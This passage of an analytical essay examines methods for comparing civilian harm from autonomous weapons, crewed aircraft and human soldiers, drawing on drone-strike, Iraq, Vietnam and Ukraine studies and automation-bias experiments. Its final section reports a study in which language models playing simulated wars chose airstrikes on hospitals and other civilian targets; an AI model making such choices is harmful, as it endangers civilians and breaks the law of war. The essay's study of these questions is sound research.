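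The phase of the war can matter just as much. *Violent Deaths of Iraqi Civilians, 2003–2008* (Hicks, Dardagan and colleagues, 2011) attributes 7,252 civilian deaths to the American-led coalition in the first year of the Iraq war and 530 in the third. The coalition had much the same weapons in both years, but only the first included the invasion.

Doctrine, a force's rules and habits for using weapons, is the most troublesome confounder because commanders who change weapons often change the rules at the same time.

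### A safer weapon that does more harm

Suppose crewed aircraft harm civilians in 2% of their strikes under strict rules and 10% under loose ones. An autonomous weapon harms civilians half as often under each set of rules, in 1% of strikes under strict rules and 5% under loose ones. But if the air force carries out 90% of its crewed strikes under strict rules and only 20% of its autonomous ones, the autonomous weapon harms civilians in 4.2% of its strikes overall, compared with 2.8% for crewed aircraft.

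| | Crewed aircraft | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes under strict rules | 90 | 20 |
| Of these, strikes that harm civilians | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Strikes under loose rules | 10 | 80 |
| Of these, strikes that harm civilians | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Harmful strikes per 100 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The autonomous weapon harms civilians in 50% more of its strikes, even though it is safer under each set of rules. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happens because most of the autonomous strikes took place under the rules that make any weapon more dangerous to civilians.

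If the records show which rules applied to each strike, a researcher can correct for this by applying the autonomous weapon's two rates to the crewed aircraft's mix of rules. Ninety strikes at 1% and ten at 5% give 1.4 harmful strikes per 100, half the crewed aircraft's rate.

The correction works only if both weapons were used for some strikes under each set of rules. If the air force had used autonomous weapons only under loose rules and crewed aircraft only under strict ones, no calculation could separate the weapon's effect from that of the rules. The comparisons of American drones outside battlefields with jets over battlefields come close to this problem.

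### The same drones under a stricter rule

One way to separate a weapon's effects from those of the rules for its use is to study a force that changed its rules but kept the same weapon. *Double Standards*, by Shyam Raman, Paul Lushenko and Sarah Kreps, does this for American drone strikes in Pakistan.

Under President George W. Bush, officials could approve a strike if they were reasonably certain that it would not kill civilians. In May 2013 President Barack Obama announced a stricter standard of "near certainty" for places where the United States was not officially at war. Officials also had to be nearly certain of the target's identity, unable to capture him, and satisfied that he posed a continuing and imminent threat to Americans.

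The standard affects several steps in approving a strike. Analysts build a case that the target is worth attacking. Software estimates the likely harm to civilians based on the munition, the terrain and the movement of people nearby. A lawyer then reviews the strike against the rules and a maximum number of expected civilian deaths, which officials can raise or lower. The stricter standard meant closer scrutiny at each of these steps.

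The researchers used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's database, which is based on press reports and official statements. They took the midpoint between the lowest and highest figures when reports disagreed about civilian deaths. The study's text mentions 351 strikes, but its summary table covers 430. The Bureau had already counted 413 by early 2015.

Former officials told them in interviews that the government had begun applying the standard about two years before the speech, so they set the start of the policy at July 2011. Subtracting the figures in their table for the two dates gives figures for three periods.

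| | Before July 2011 | July 2011 to May 2013 | After May 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 263 | 106 | 61 |
| Civilian deaths | 607 | 83 | 7 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Strikes per month, in months with any | 5.2 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

A comparison of averages before and after July 2011 would credit the rule with every improvement over fifteen years. The researchers instead used regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just on either side of a cutoff, which differ in little but the treatment. Here the cutoff is a date, and the model is roughly:

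*Civilian deaths in a month = baseline + β × (1 from July 2011, 0 before) + trend + chance*

The model fits one trend line to the months before the cutoff and another to the months after it, and β is the gap between the lines at the cutoff. Better cameras or more experienced crews should change the trend gradually, whereas a new rule should produce a sudden drop.

The main estimate, from the 22 months on either side of the cutoff, is that civilian deaths fell by about 12 per month, or 2 per strike. The share of the dead whom reports described as combatants rose by about 20 percentage points. With 48 months on either side, the estimated drop is 9 or 10 civilian deaths per month.

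To estimate how many civilian deaths the policy prevented, the researchers gave each later strike a death toll drawn at random from Obama's earlier strikes, and repeated this 5,000 times. The simulated strikes averaged 2.8 civilian deaths each. Subtracting the actual deaths from the simulated total gave an estimate of about 320 deaths averted.

They also checked whether the number of strikes, the number of combatants killed or the weather changed suddenly in July 2011. The rule should not have directly altered any of these, and they found no sudden change. When they moved the cutoff month by month from October 2010 to May 2013, the most significant drop was close to July 2011. Leaving out the period between July 2011 and the speech raised the estimate to about 15 deaths per month.

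The results are less certain than this suggests. Researchers usually accept an estimate if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In the calculation that allows most fully for uncertainty, these probabilities are between 7% and 23%. The researchers also found no sudden drop when they analysed individual strikes instead of monthly totals, although the rule was supposed to work by changing decisions about individual strikes.

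The July 2011 date is another weakness. The researchers confirmed it with a statistical test that searches the casualty data for the point where the trend changes most, and a jump measured at a date chosen this way will tend to look large. The interviews are independent evidence, but they rely on the recollections of officials who had a stake in the policy. The guidance also spread over a period 18 to 30 months before the speech.

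The margin of error for the break runs from May to August 2011. American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan that May, which badly damaged relations between the United States and Pakistan and gave other militants a reason to change their habits. When the cutoff is a date, the estimated effect of the rule includes the effects of everything else that changed around that date.

Civilian deaths per strike also seem to have been falling before the rule changed, as in Barela and Plaw's figures for 2009 and 2010. The estimate of 320 averted deaths assumes that without the new rule, strikes would have kept killing civilians at the average rate of Obama's earlier strikes, including those of 2009, so it is closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

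Two other common doubts are less serious. Press reports from Pakistan's tribal areas are unreliable, but bad reporting could explain the drop only if it changed at about the same time as the rule. Deaths per month fell from 7.7 to 0.6 using the lowest figure for each strike, and from 16.1 to 2.8 using the highest. The number of strikes also fell, but mostly after the speech. At the old rate of 2.3 deaths per strike, the strikes between July 2011 and May 2013 would have killed nearly 11 civilians a month, but they killed 3.6.

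Critics such as the lawyer Jameel Jaffer argued that the stricter limits had only a marginal effect. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the researchers reply that this view depends on dating the policy from the speech, which came after most of the fall.

Bennett-Jones (2015), writing for the Bureau, lists other possible causes of the fall, including better intelligence, missiles with smaller charges, and drones that could stay in the air longer. Yemen provides a rough test of the rule's effect, because the same rule applied there. Before the speech, 54 strikes in Yemen killed 49 to 56 civilians, about one per strike. Afterwards, 23 strikes killed 7 to 24. The rate may therefore have fallen by two thirds or not at all. Bennett-Jones suggests that the United States knew less about Yemen, and that the military, which had more control there, may have applied the rule less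 rigorously than the CIA did in Pakistan. If so, the rule had less effect where people applied it less rigorously.

### The same weapons in different hands

Another approach is to compare forces that use the same weapon. Hicks and colleagues analysed 60,481 civilian deaths in Iraq between March 2003 and March 2008, all from events that lasted no more than two days. The records came from Iraq Body Count, which collects press reports and checks them against hospital, morgue and official figures.

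The researchers sorted the killers into three main groups. The first was coalition forces, who wore uniforms. The researchers classified attackers without uniforms as anti-coalition if they struck a coalition target or an allied one, such as an Iraqi police checkpoint, and as "unknown" if they struck civilians where there was no military target.

| Weapon | Who used it | Events | Civilians killed per event | Women and children among victims of known age and sex |
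|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arms | Coalition | 489 | 2 | 31% |
| Small arms | Anti-coalition | 645 | 2 | 2% |
| Suicide bomb | Anti-coalition | 441 | 8 | 14% |
| Suicide bomb | Unknown | 282 | 19 | 32% |
| Roadside bomb | Anti-coalition | 692 | 2 | 8% |
| Roadside bomb | Unknown | 712 | 2 | 35% |
| Air attack without ground fire | Coalition | 252 | 9 | 69% |

Suicide bombers killed more than twice as many civilians per event when they attacked civilians as when they attacked coalition targets. The bombs were broadly similar, so most of the difference probably came from the choice of target. A study that recorded only "suicide bomb" would average the two kinds of attack and hide this difference.

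The figures for small arms look like even stronger evidence that the user matters more than the weapon. Coalition and anti-coalition gunfire killed the same number of civilians per event, but women and children were 31% of the coalition's identified victims and only 2% of the other side's. Hicks and colleagues suggest one reason is that anti-coalition fighters could recognise a uniformed soldier, while coalition soldiers faced opponents who looked like civilians.

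The definitions may explain much of the rest. The database counts ordinary police officers as civilians, and anti-coalition fighters often attacked the police, nearly all of whom were presumably men. Many of the "civilians" these fighters shot may therefore have been their intended targets. The coalition figure is also uncertain because reports gave no age for 41% of the coalition's gunfire victims.

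The table also shows differences between weapons used by the same force. Coalition air attacks killed more than four times as many civilians per event as coalition gunfire, and women and children made up more than twice the share of the civilians killed. This doesn't prove that aircraft were worse than rifles for the same task, since soldiers mostly shot at people they could see and aircraft often hit buildings. The data include only events in which at least one civilian died, so they cannot show how often either weapon killed no civilians.

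The results leave out most of the civilians the coalition killed. About 65% of those deaths occurred in longer battles, such as those in Fallujah and during the invasion, or appeared only in summary reports from hospitals and morgues.

Bales and Mutschler's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* compares the same air forces under different rules. When the Saudi and Emirati air forces joined the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Syria, they worked with American intelligence and under American targeting rules, and hit a narrower range of mostly military targets. In Yemen, where the two countries led their own campaign, more than a third of over 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022 hit civilian sites, including farms, markets and hospitals, and researchers could not identify 39% of the targets.

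The comparison holds constant the air forces and, to a large extent, the aircraft, but not the enemy or the aims of the war. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had different reasons for fighting in Yemen, and might have chosen different targets even with an American lawyer present.

### A score rounded to a whole number

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, studied how the United States chose places to bomb in the Vietnam War. Commanders were more likely to bomb areas where the insurgency was already strong, so a simple comparison would find more insurgents in heavily bombed places even if the bombing had no effect. An unusually clean comparison was possible because a computer rounded its results.

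An American program rated the security of each hamlet in South Vietnam from the answers to 169 questions. The program calculated a continuous score between 1 and 5 but rounded it to the nearest whole number before printing it. A hamlet that scored 2.49 appeared as a 2 and one that scored 2.51 as a 3, although the two were almost equally secure. The air force used the printed score as one factor in planning its weekly bombing, and hamlets just below a rounding point were significantly more likely to be bombed than those just above it.

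Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just below the rounding points with those just above. The two groups had been similar beforehand, and there was no sign that the military systematically used the score to allocate ground troops or ships. In a 1969 trial, officials calculated the scores but did not distribute them, and hamlets just below a rounding point fared no differently from those just above. These findings support the view that the bombing caused the later differences.

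Compared with no bombing, the average amount of bombing in the sample raised the chance that a village had a squad of local communist guerrillas by 27 percentage points, from a sample average of 38%. It made insurgent attacks on local forces, officials or civilians 9 points more likely. It also made the local government 25 points less likely to collect taxes and reduced access to primary school by 16 points. Few people moved away, although some American strategists had hoped that bombing would drive villagers into the cities.

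Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its score in the next quarter and made more bombing likely. A researcher who compared bombing and insurgency without using the rounding points could not have told which caused the other.

The study compares more bombing with less under the same rules in the same war. It doesn't compare bombers with another weapon, and it measures control of the countryside, not civilian deaths. Its results apply only to hamlets near a rounding threshold, and hamlets firmly held by either side might have reacted differently.

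Its method could still be useful for newer systems. Software such as Lavender also turns many pieces of information into a rating. If an army attacked only people whose rating passed a fixed cutoff, a researcher with the exact ratings could compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it.

Dell and Querubin also compared two doctrines. The US Marine Corps commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, where it stationed small units in villages, worked with local security forces and provided development aid. The US Army commanded the neighbouring region and relied on overwhelming firepower and large raids. Hamlets just on the Marines' side of the boundary suffered fewer insurgent attacks and had better public services, and their people viewed the United States and their own government more favourably.

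The hamlets on the two sides had similar geography and had previously suffered similar numbers of attacks, and the soldiers had similar aptitude test scores. Dell and Querubin acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of the Marines' approach mattered, and that the Army and the Marines could have differed in other ways.

Both services belonged to the same military, but doctrine affected how much heavy firepower each used near villages. A researcher who adjusted for the number of bombs and shells to try to compare the two doctrines fairly would remove one of the main differences between them.

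Doctrine is hard to record because written rules may not describe what soldiers do. Dell and Querubin cite a survey of generals who had commanded troops in Vietnam. Only 19% said the whole chain of command had followed the rules of engagement carefully before the massacre at My Lai became public, and 15% said the rules had not been a particular consideration in day-to-day operations. Classifying strikes by the written rules would often have put them in the wrong group.

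### Five days without attacks near Kherson

The ceasefire of October 2026 in southern Ukraine changed the rules for using weapons overnight, while the weapons stayed in place. It covered the area around Oleshky, an occupied town across the Dnipro river from the city of Kherson, so that aid could reach the town and residents could leave. It ran from 3 a.m. on 27 October until late on 1 November, according to Altman's *Ukraine Regretting White House-Brokered Temporary Ceasefire In Strategic Riverside Town Of Oleshky* (2026). Strikes continued elsewhere in Ukraine, including Kyiv, according to CNA's *Russia, Ukraine begin Oleshky ceasefire but keep up strikes elsewhere* (2026).

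The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded 111 civilian casualties in the Kherson region in October, fewer than in previous months, and said that the drop "may be partly linked" to the ceasefire. Only five days of the ceasefire fell in October, so it can explain only part of the drop. If almost all of the 111 casualties came in the other 26 days, the rate was 4.3 a day, and five more days at that rate would have added about 21. The ceasefire would then explain a drop of about a sixth, from 132 to 111.

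Any larger fall must have another cause. Altman cites reports that Ukrainian drones had already driven Russian forces out of much of Oleshky and up to 30 kilometres behind the front, which had reduced attacks across the river. That reduction would be an effect of weapons, and anyone comparing October with September would wrongly credit it to the truce.

The days of the ceasefire are better evidence than the monthly total. The mission documented no casualties from attacks in the region on those days, when about 21 would have been normal. The drones and their pilots were still there, so the drop came from the change in orders.

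Landmines stayed dangerous during the ceasefire, and the Russians had to clear them from the roads to Oleshky before aid could get through. Here the weapon's autonomy limited what a change of rules could achieve. An autonomous drone would be different because it flies for only minutes or hours and its crew can stop launching it.

The ceasefire may also have increased harm later. Oleksandr Prokudin, the governor of the Kherson region, said Russia had used it to bring soldiers, drones and ammunition back into Oleshky, and that he expected drone attacks to rise above the existing 700–800 a day. Altman could not verify these claims. If they are true, a study that stopped on 1 November would include the lives the truce saved but not the deaths it later caused.

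### When the weapon changes the rules

All of these designs try to hold either the weapon or the rules constant, which assumes the two are separate. But a new weapon can lead a force to change its rules.

Some of the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan were signature strikes, which targeted people because they behaved like militants, without the CIA knowing their names. These strikes depended on watching people for long periods, which drones made easier. *Double Standards* calls the lack of risk to American soldiers a moral hazard. Obama used drones outside declared war zones at ten times Bush's rate, and later said that the "machinery" had started "becoming too easy".

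Drones may also have made the stricter rule possible. A crew can be nearly certain that no civilians are present only if it can watch until a target's family has left, and a jet low on fuel cannot wait that long. If drones did make the rule possible, part of the effect that the Pakistan study attributes to the rule was due to the aircraft.

Bales and Mutschler make a similar argument about guided bombs. They think these bombs reduced the number of missed targets but also made more things worth attacking, including Yemen's farms and wells. In their view, the Saudi and Emirati air forces would have considered it a waste to carpet-bomb the farms and wells with unguided bombs. Bales and Mutschler don't test this against what the two countries would have done without guided bombs, and air forces without them have bombed farmland before.

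It is important to distinguish the effect with rules held fixed from the total effect. The first is the change in harm when a force replaces one weapon with another and keeps its rules the same. The second also includes any increase or decrease in harm from rule changes that the new weapon brings about.

In the invented example, the figures of 2.8 and 4.2 harmful strikes per 100 could mean either that the weapon reduced harm or that it increased it. Suppose the air force had always fought under loose rules in one region and gave the autonomous weapons to its units there. Crewed aircraft with the same mix of rules would have harmed civilians in 8.4 strikes per 100, so the weapon halved the harm. Now suppose the whole force mostly followed strict rules until the weapons arrived, and commanders then relaxed the rules because no pilot was at risk. Then the weapon raised harm from 2.8 to 4.2 strikes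 per 100.

The force might have relaxed its rules for some strikes even without the weapon. In that case, the weapon reduced harm if fewer than about 72 of every 100 strikes would otherwise have followed strict rules, and increased it if more would have.

| Question | Comparison in the example | Effect of the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| What does it do if loose rules came first? | 8.4 to 4.2 | Halves harm |
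| What does it do if it caused the change of rules? | 2.8 to 4.2 | Raises harm by half |
| What would it do if the rules had stayed mostly strict? | 2.8 to 1.4 | Halves harm |

An army whose rules are settled and well enforced can use the fixed-rules effect to choose between two weapons. A government deciding whether to ban a weapon needs the total effect, since it can't assume that every army will keep its old rules.

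If a weapon leads a commander to relax the rules, any resulting civilian deaths are part of its effect on the war, even if manufacturers can reasonably argue that they should not be blamed for the commander's decision. The total effect also includes the lives saved if a weapon that can wait for hours leads an army to adopt stricter rules.

### A study that could isolate autonomy

The best study would randomly assign whether a person or the software chose each target. Suppose a brigade has a drone that can work in either mode. Before each flight, the commander sets the area, the class of target and the maximum acceptable risk to civilians. A computer then decides at random, with equal odds, whether the software may choose and attack a target by itself or a pilot must choose. The drone, the warhead, the enemy and the rules would be the same on average, so any consistent difference in harm would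 come from who chose the target.

The commander must set the rules without knowing the result of the draw, since knowing it might make them more cautious with one mode. The people who examine the footage afterwards should not know it either. The analysis should keep each flight in the group it was assigned to. If a pilot takes over from the software whenever the scene looks confusing, and those flights are counted in the pilots' group, the software will look safer than it is because the pilots will have all the hard cases.

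This design would measure the effect of autonomy with the rules held fixed. To measure the total effect, the army would instead randomly give half of the brigades the autonomous mode and let every brigade set its own rules. Researchers would then compare all the harm in each brigade's sector, including harm from additional attacks. Running both studies would show how much of the total effect came from changes in the rules.

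The number of attacks needed depends on how rare harm is. A researcher would need about 2,300 attacks in each mode to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between harm in 1% of attacks and harm in 2%. About 430 in each mode would be enough to detect a difference between 5% and 10%. Prokudin's figure of 700–800 drone attacks a day on one stretch of river suggests that an army could collect the larger sample for both modes in about a week.

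The law could be an obstacle to the study, because attackers must choose the means that minimise civilian harm. A commander with good reason to believe that one mode was more dangerous to civilians could not pick the mode at random. The study would therefore be defensible only while nobody knew which mode was more dangerous, and the army would have to stop it once the results became clear.

If an army refused to randomize, researchers would need another source of random variation. *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes* (Mahmood and Jetter, 2019) used wind, because American drones carried out fewer strikes in Pakistan on windy days and wind should not otherwise affect whether terrorists attack a few days later. A conventional analysis found no link between strikes and later terrorism, but the analysis based on wind found that strikes increased it and may have led to 2,964 deaths in terrorist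 attacks between 2006 and 2016.

If that figure is even roughly right, indirect deaths from the strikes outnumbered the civilian deaths in the Bureau's records several times over. A study of autonomous weapons that counted only people hit by the weapons would miss such deaths.

Wind would be less useful for isolating autonomy, because it grounds piloted and autonomous drones alike. Radio jamming stops only the piloted ones, but the enemy chooses when to jam and is likely to do so during an offensive, when more people die for other reasons.

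A cutoff inside the software would be better. Suppose a drone attacks on its own when it is at least 80% confident that it has found a tank, and otherwise asks a pilot to decide. Objects that score 79% and 81% should be nearly identical, as the hamlets near the rounding points were in Vietnam. A researcher could compare how often the drone attacked a tractor in each group. This would measure the effect of autonomy only for doubtful targets, but those are the cases where a human check is supposed to help most.

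The cutoff design needs the exact confidence score for every object the drone examined, including those it did not attack. Both designs need a record of the rules in force at the time, including the accepted risk to civilians as a number, and of whether a pilot's radio link would have worked. They also need the unit, place and time of each flight, so that researchers can check that the two groups were alike.

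## Comparing human and machine errors

To show that an autonomous weapon would harm fewer civilians than soldiers do, a researcher needs two error rates, one for the weapon and one for the soldiers it would replace. Suppose a manufacturer's software mistakes one civilian lorry in a hundred for a military one. The software is more accurate than drone pilots who misidentify five in a hundred, but less accurate than pilots who misidentify one in five hundred. The manufacturer can measure its software's error rate on a test range, but armies don't publish a comparable figure for their pilots.

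Software can also let a military lorry pass, and its designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. A drone that attacks only when its software is 95% confident, instead of 80%, will hit fewer civilian lorries and miss more military ones. Soldiers make the same trade-off when they are ordered to wait until they are sure. Because a weapon that never fired would hit no civilians, a fair comparison has to include the number of real targets that the soldiers and the software each missed.

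### Two thousand harmful incidents

Much of what outsiders know about soldiers' mistakes comes from CNA, the research organisation for which Larry Lewis studied drone strikes. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 incidents in which armed forces harmed civilians, in wars including those in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Analysts reconstruct each incident from investigation reports, combat system data and press coverage, then look for recurring causes. CNA first used this method to study friendly fire, in which troops hit their own side.

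CNA's analysts found that in about half of the incidents that harmed civilians in Afghanistan, troops had attacked the civilians themselves because they mistook them for fighters. CNA calls this misidentification, and more accurate bombs do not prevent it. In one case that CNA described in 2018, coalition forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Commanders had assumed that civilians were harmed because they were near a real target, which armed forces call collateral damage. They introduced safeguards based on that assumption between 2006 and 2008, but the number of harmful incidents kept rising.

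CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* sorts the causes of civilian harm into 12 pathways and reports that every incident followed at least one of them. The table lists five groups of mechanisms that Lewis and Ilachinski describe, beside four software tools that CNA suggests as starting points.

| Cause | What happens | Suggested software |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification: misperception | Civilians look or behave like a threat, or troops fail to recognise a hospital | Recognise red crosses and other protected symbols |
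| Misidentification: misassociation | Troops attach information about a real target to civilians, for example by losing one car and following another | Warn that the tracked vehicle has changed |
| Collateral damage: expected | The attacker foresaw the harm and accepted it | None of the four |
| Collateral damage: unexpected presence | Nobody saw the civilians, or they arrived late | Warn of new arrivals, and compare the latest image with the one used in planning |
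| Collateral damage: unexpected effects | The weapon misses, its blast reaches too far, or something at the target also explodes | None of the four |

Drone operators often zoom in just before they fire, so they may not see someone walking towards the target. Software that kept watching the wider scene could warn them. It could also notice that a car has arrived outside a house since planners estimated the risk. Red crosses are easy to miss through infrared cameras, which show colour poorly. The Australian armed forces have tried out software that recognises protected symbols.

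CNA maintains that artificial intelligence could at least partly reduce the harm from all 12 pathways. Lewis and Ilachinski used their own judgement to match causes with techniques, and they warn readers to treat the resulting chart as no more than generally plausible. The chart includes no estimate of how many of the 2,000 incidents the software would have prevented.

The four tools are also meant to warn a person, who can then hold fire. Designers could program an autonomous weapon to break off an attack in response to the same warnings. But an autonomous weapon that targets people would also have to tell a girl with a sickle from a man with a rifle, which is much harder than recognising a red cross.

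Armies have also reduced their mistakes without artificial intelligence. American troops in Iraq caused more than 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005 by firing at people who seemed to threaten checkpoints or convoys. The number fell sharply after they changed their procedures that summer. In Afghanistan, civilian harm fell by 20% within a year of changes based on CNA's analysis. Other safeguards failed. Some drivers mistook green warning lasers for a signal to go, and soldiers fired when the drivers didn't stop. Forces in Afghanistan gave up warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, but CNA found that this increased harm overall because soldiers lost one of their few ways to warn drivers.

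The human error rate changes with training and procedure, so a weapon might seem safer than soldiers in 2008 but more dangerous than soldiers in the same war in 2011.

The 2,000 incidents can't provide that rate because they include only attacks that harmed civilians. Suppose misidentification caused 1,000 of them. If the troops made 20,000 attacks in total, they misidentified the target in 5% of them. If they made a million, the rate was 0.1%. A weapon that misidentified its target in 1% of attacks would make this error a fifth as often as the troops in the first case, but ten times as often in the second.

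Collections of harmful incidents also leave out cases where human judgement prevented harm. A helicopter crew in Afghanistan saw two people digging in a road and thought they might be laying a bomb. Because the crew did not have to attack at once, they moved to look from another angle, saw that the two were children and held fire. Nobody was hurt, so the case would not appear in such a collection.

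CNA calculated a rate for the international force in Afghanistan by dividing the number of strikes that harmed civilians by the number of all strikes. When the rate rose in January 2011, CNA's analysts alerted headquarters, which changed its operations, and the rate fell again. Lewis and Ilachinski report that the rate rose and fell but don't give its level. The rate would also combine strikes on misidentified civilians with strikes that harmed bystanders, so it could not be compared with the error rate of recognition software.

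### Real soldiers and ideal ones

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that a machine lacks the understanding and compassion that the laws of war require. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller replies that these critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, isn't swayed by fear or anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Heller cites decades of psychological research showing that bias, exhaustion, stress and prejudice distort people's decisions, especially when they are in danger.

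Heller considers it only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers do. He considers compassion irrelevant to whether an attack is lawful, and believes that anger and stress cause more deaths in combat than compassion prevents. He thinks people still decide to kill when they use these weapons, because they choose which kinds of people and objects the weapons will attack.

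Strong evidence of human weakness, supported by CNA's finding on misidentification, shows that the human standard is lower than critics assume. It doesn't show whether a particular machine meets that standard, and Heller gives no date by which his prediction should have come true. The argument about who decides also weakens his case. If people choose the target descriptions, their prejudices can enter the software, and every copy of the weapon will then repeat the same mistake, whereas a prejudiced sniper affects one stretch of front.

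Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reject the idea that removing emotion makes killing more humane. They point out that some of the worst episodes in history involved systematic, detached killing. They argue that autonomous weapons weaken the moral agency of those who kill and encourage people to value their targets less. Both effects would erode the restraint that limits violence. This worry is close to Shany and Shereshevsky's argument that machines would use all the force the law allows.

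Heller and his opponents disagree partly about where the harm in war comes from. If most civilians die because frightened or angry soldiers break good rules, a machine that follows the rules would save lives. But if many die because soldiers follow bad rules, such as an order to attack anything that moves in a "red zone", a more obedient weapon would kill more of them. An error rate can't settle this because it counts departures from the target description, so a drone told to attack every moving car makes no errors by doing so.

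Renic and Schwarz rely on history and moral argument, and they don't measure how people who use autonomous weapons change. Researchers could look for the effect they describe by checking whether units given these weapons widen their target descriptions or accept a higher risk to civilians over time.

Heller is most persuaded by a different objection, that governments may go to war more readily if machines replace soldiers, because they will lose fewer of their own people. He adds that critics understate the problem, because a weapon that killed fewer civilians would remove another reason to stay at peace. But he thinks the objection applies to most weapons of the past century, so it is more an objection to modern warfare than to autonomy.

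### People who receive a machine's advice

When software proposes a target and a person approves it, their combined error rate can differ from that of either alone. People may accept bad advice because it comes from a machine (automation bias) or reject good advice for the same reason (algorithm aversion).

Air defence crews have killed people both by rejecting a correct computer identification and by accepting a wrong one. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003 the crew of an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait accepted their computer's misclassification of a British jet as a missile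 and killed the two men in it.

In *Black Box Warfare*, the most direct test with soldiers, Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross (2026) rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and asked 2,015 Israeli military personnel to judge proposed strikes in two experiments. Participants were more reluctant to approve strikes proposed by software than by intelligence officers, especially when many civilians were at risk. This difference disappeared in the experiment that added details about the information behind a proposal. The researchers found no automation bias.

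This result contradicts a common assumption that officers will approve whatever the software proposes. But it shows only which source the participants trusted more, and they may have trusted both too much. Suppose 40 of 100 proposed strikes are justified, and officers approve 70 when an analyst proposes them and 60 when software does. The officers are warier of the software, but they still approve at least 20 unjustified strikes that it proposes.

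The effect of the added detail is also unclear. The researchers report that it led to more thoughtful judgements, which would help if it let officers spot mistakes. But if it only made wrong proposals more convincing, officers would approve more bad strikes.

An officer in a survey also knows that nobody will die and has no queue of further names to check, unlike the officers who described 20-second checks in Gaza to +972 Magazine. Kahn and colleagues think it likely that early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were wrong, and that the number of approvals reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Even if they are right, one careful decision in an experiment is weak evidence of how an officer would make the hundredth decision of a night shift. Shereshevsky stresses that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

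A larger experiment found over-reliance on algorithms in some groups. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Each participant tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Switching from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one counted as over-reliance.

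People with the least experience of artificial intelligence were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Giving officers a short introduction to such software might therefore make their judgement worse. How far people followed the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

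Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to either mistake. This may be because of their training or because of the kind of person who enters West Point. Fewer than half of the invited cadets volunteered, and none had commanded in combat.

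People also make more errors of over-reliance when an automated system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies, according to a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016) that Kahn and colleagues cite. Suppose software proposes a wrong target in 10% of cases and an alert officer catches half of these, so that 5% get through. If better software is wrong in only 2% of cases, but the officer now trusts it and catches a tenth of the errors, 1.8% get through. Fewer errors get through, but the officer now prevents 0.2 errors per 100 proposals instead of 5, so a government that relies on human approval as a safeguard would have lost most of that protection.

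### Language models choosing targets

Armed forces have also begun to use large language models, the software behind chatbots, to help plan operations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 chose targets in simulated wars.

Each simulation had six invented countries in an air conflict, all played by the same model. In each of 14 turns, every country chose three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen were diplomacy, cyber operations and other moves short of an airstrike. The other 15 were airstrikes, with five each on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as power plants and railway stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

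| | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | LLaMA 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any strike on a civilian target | 17% | About a third | 67% |
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 14.8 | 16.8 | 17.4 |

Every model attacked civilian targets, which the law forbids outright. With 30 runs per model, only the difference between Gemini and LLaMA in civilian strikes per simulation was statistically clear. Region had little effect on how often the models struck civilian targets.

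The models also grew more destructive as the simulations went on. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian strike an expected number of civilian casualties, based on the average of three real attacks on similar places. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 and one on a hospital as 210. The average expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Since one model played all the countries, it was partly responding to its own earlier attacks.

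Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 actions per simulation, so strikes on civilian targets were between 0.4% and 1.4% of all actions. A program choosing at random from the list would have made about 42 such strikes per simulation, twelve times as many as LLaMA. The models avoided civilian targets most of the time, but a planner that proposes bombing a hospital once in a few hundred actions is dangerous if nobody checks its work.

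Drinkall notes that offering so many airstrikes may have encouraged the models to attack, and that the test has no human baseline. Military staff given the same list might have chosen to strike hospitals less often, or never. Without results from people, the test can rank models but can't show whether any of them is worse than the staff it would advise.

The ranking is also out of date because newer models have replaced all three. The test did not include Anthropic's Claude, which US forces reportedly used in the war against Iran. The 2025 scores don't show whether later models choose civilian targets less often. Drinkall designed the test so that others could repeat it, and repeating it with current models and a group of trained officers would show both whether the models have improved and how they compare with humans.

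### On the test range and at the front

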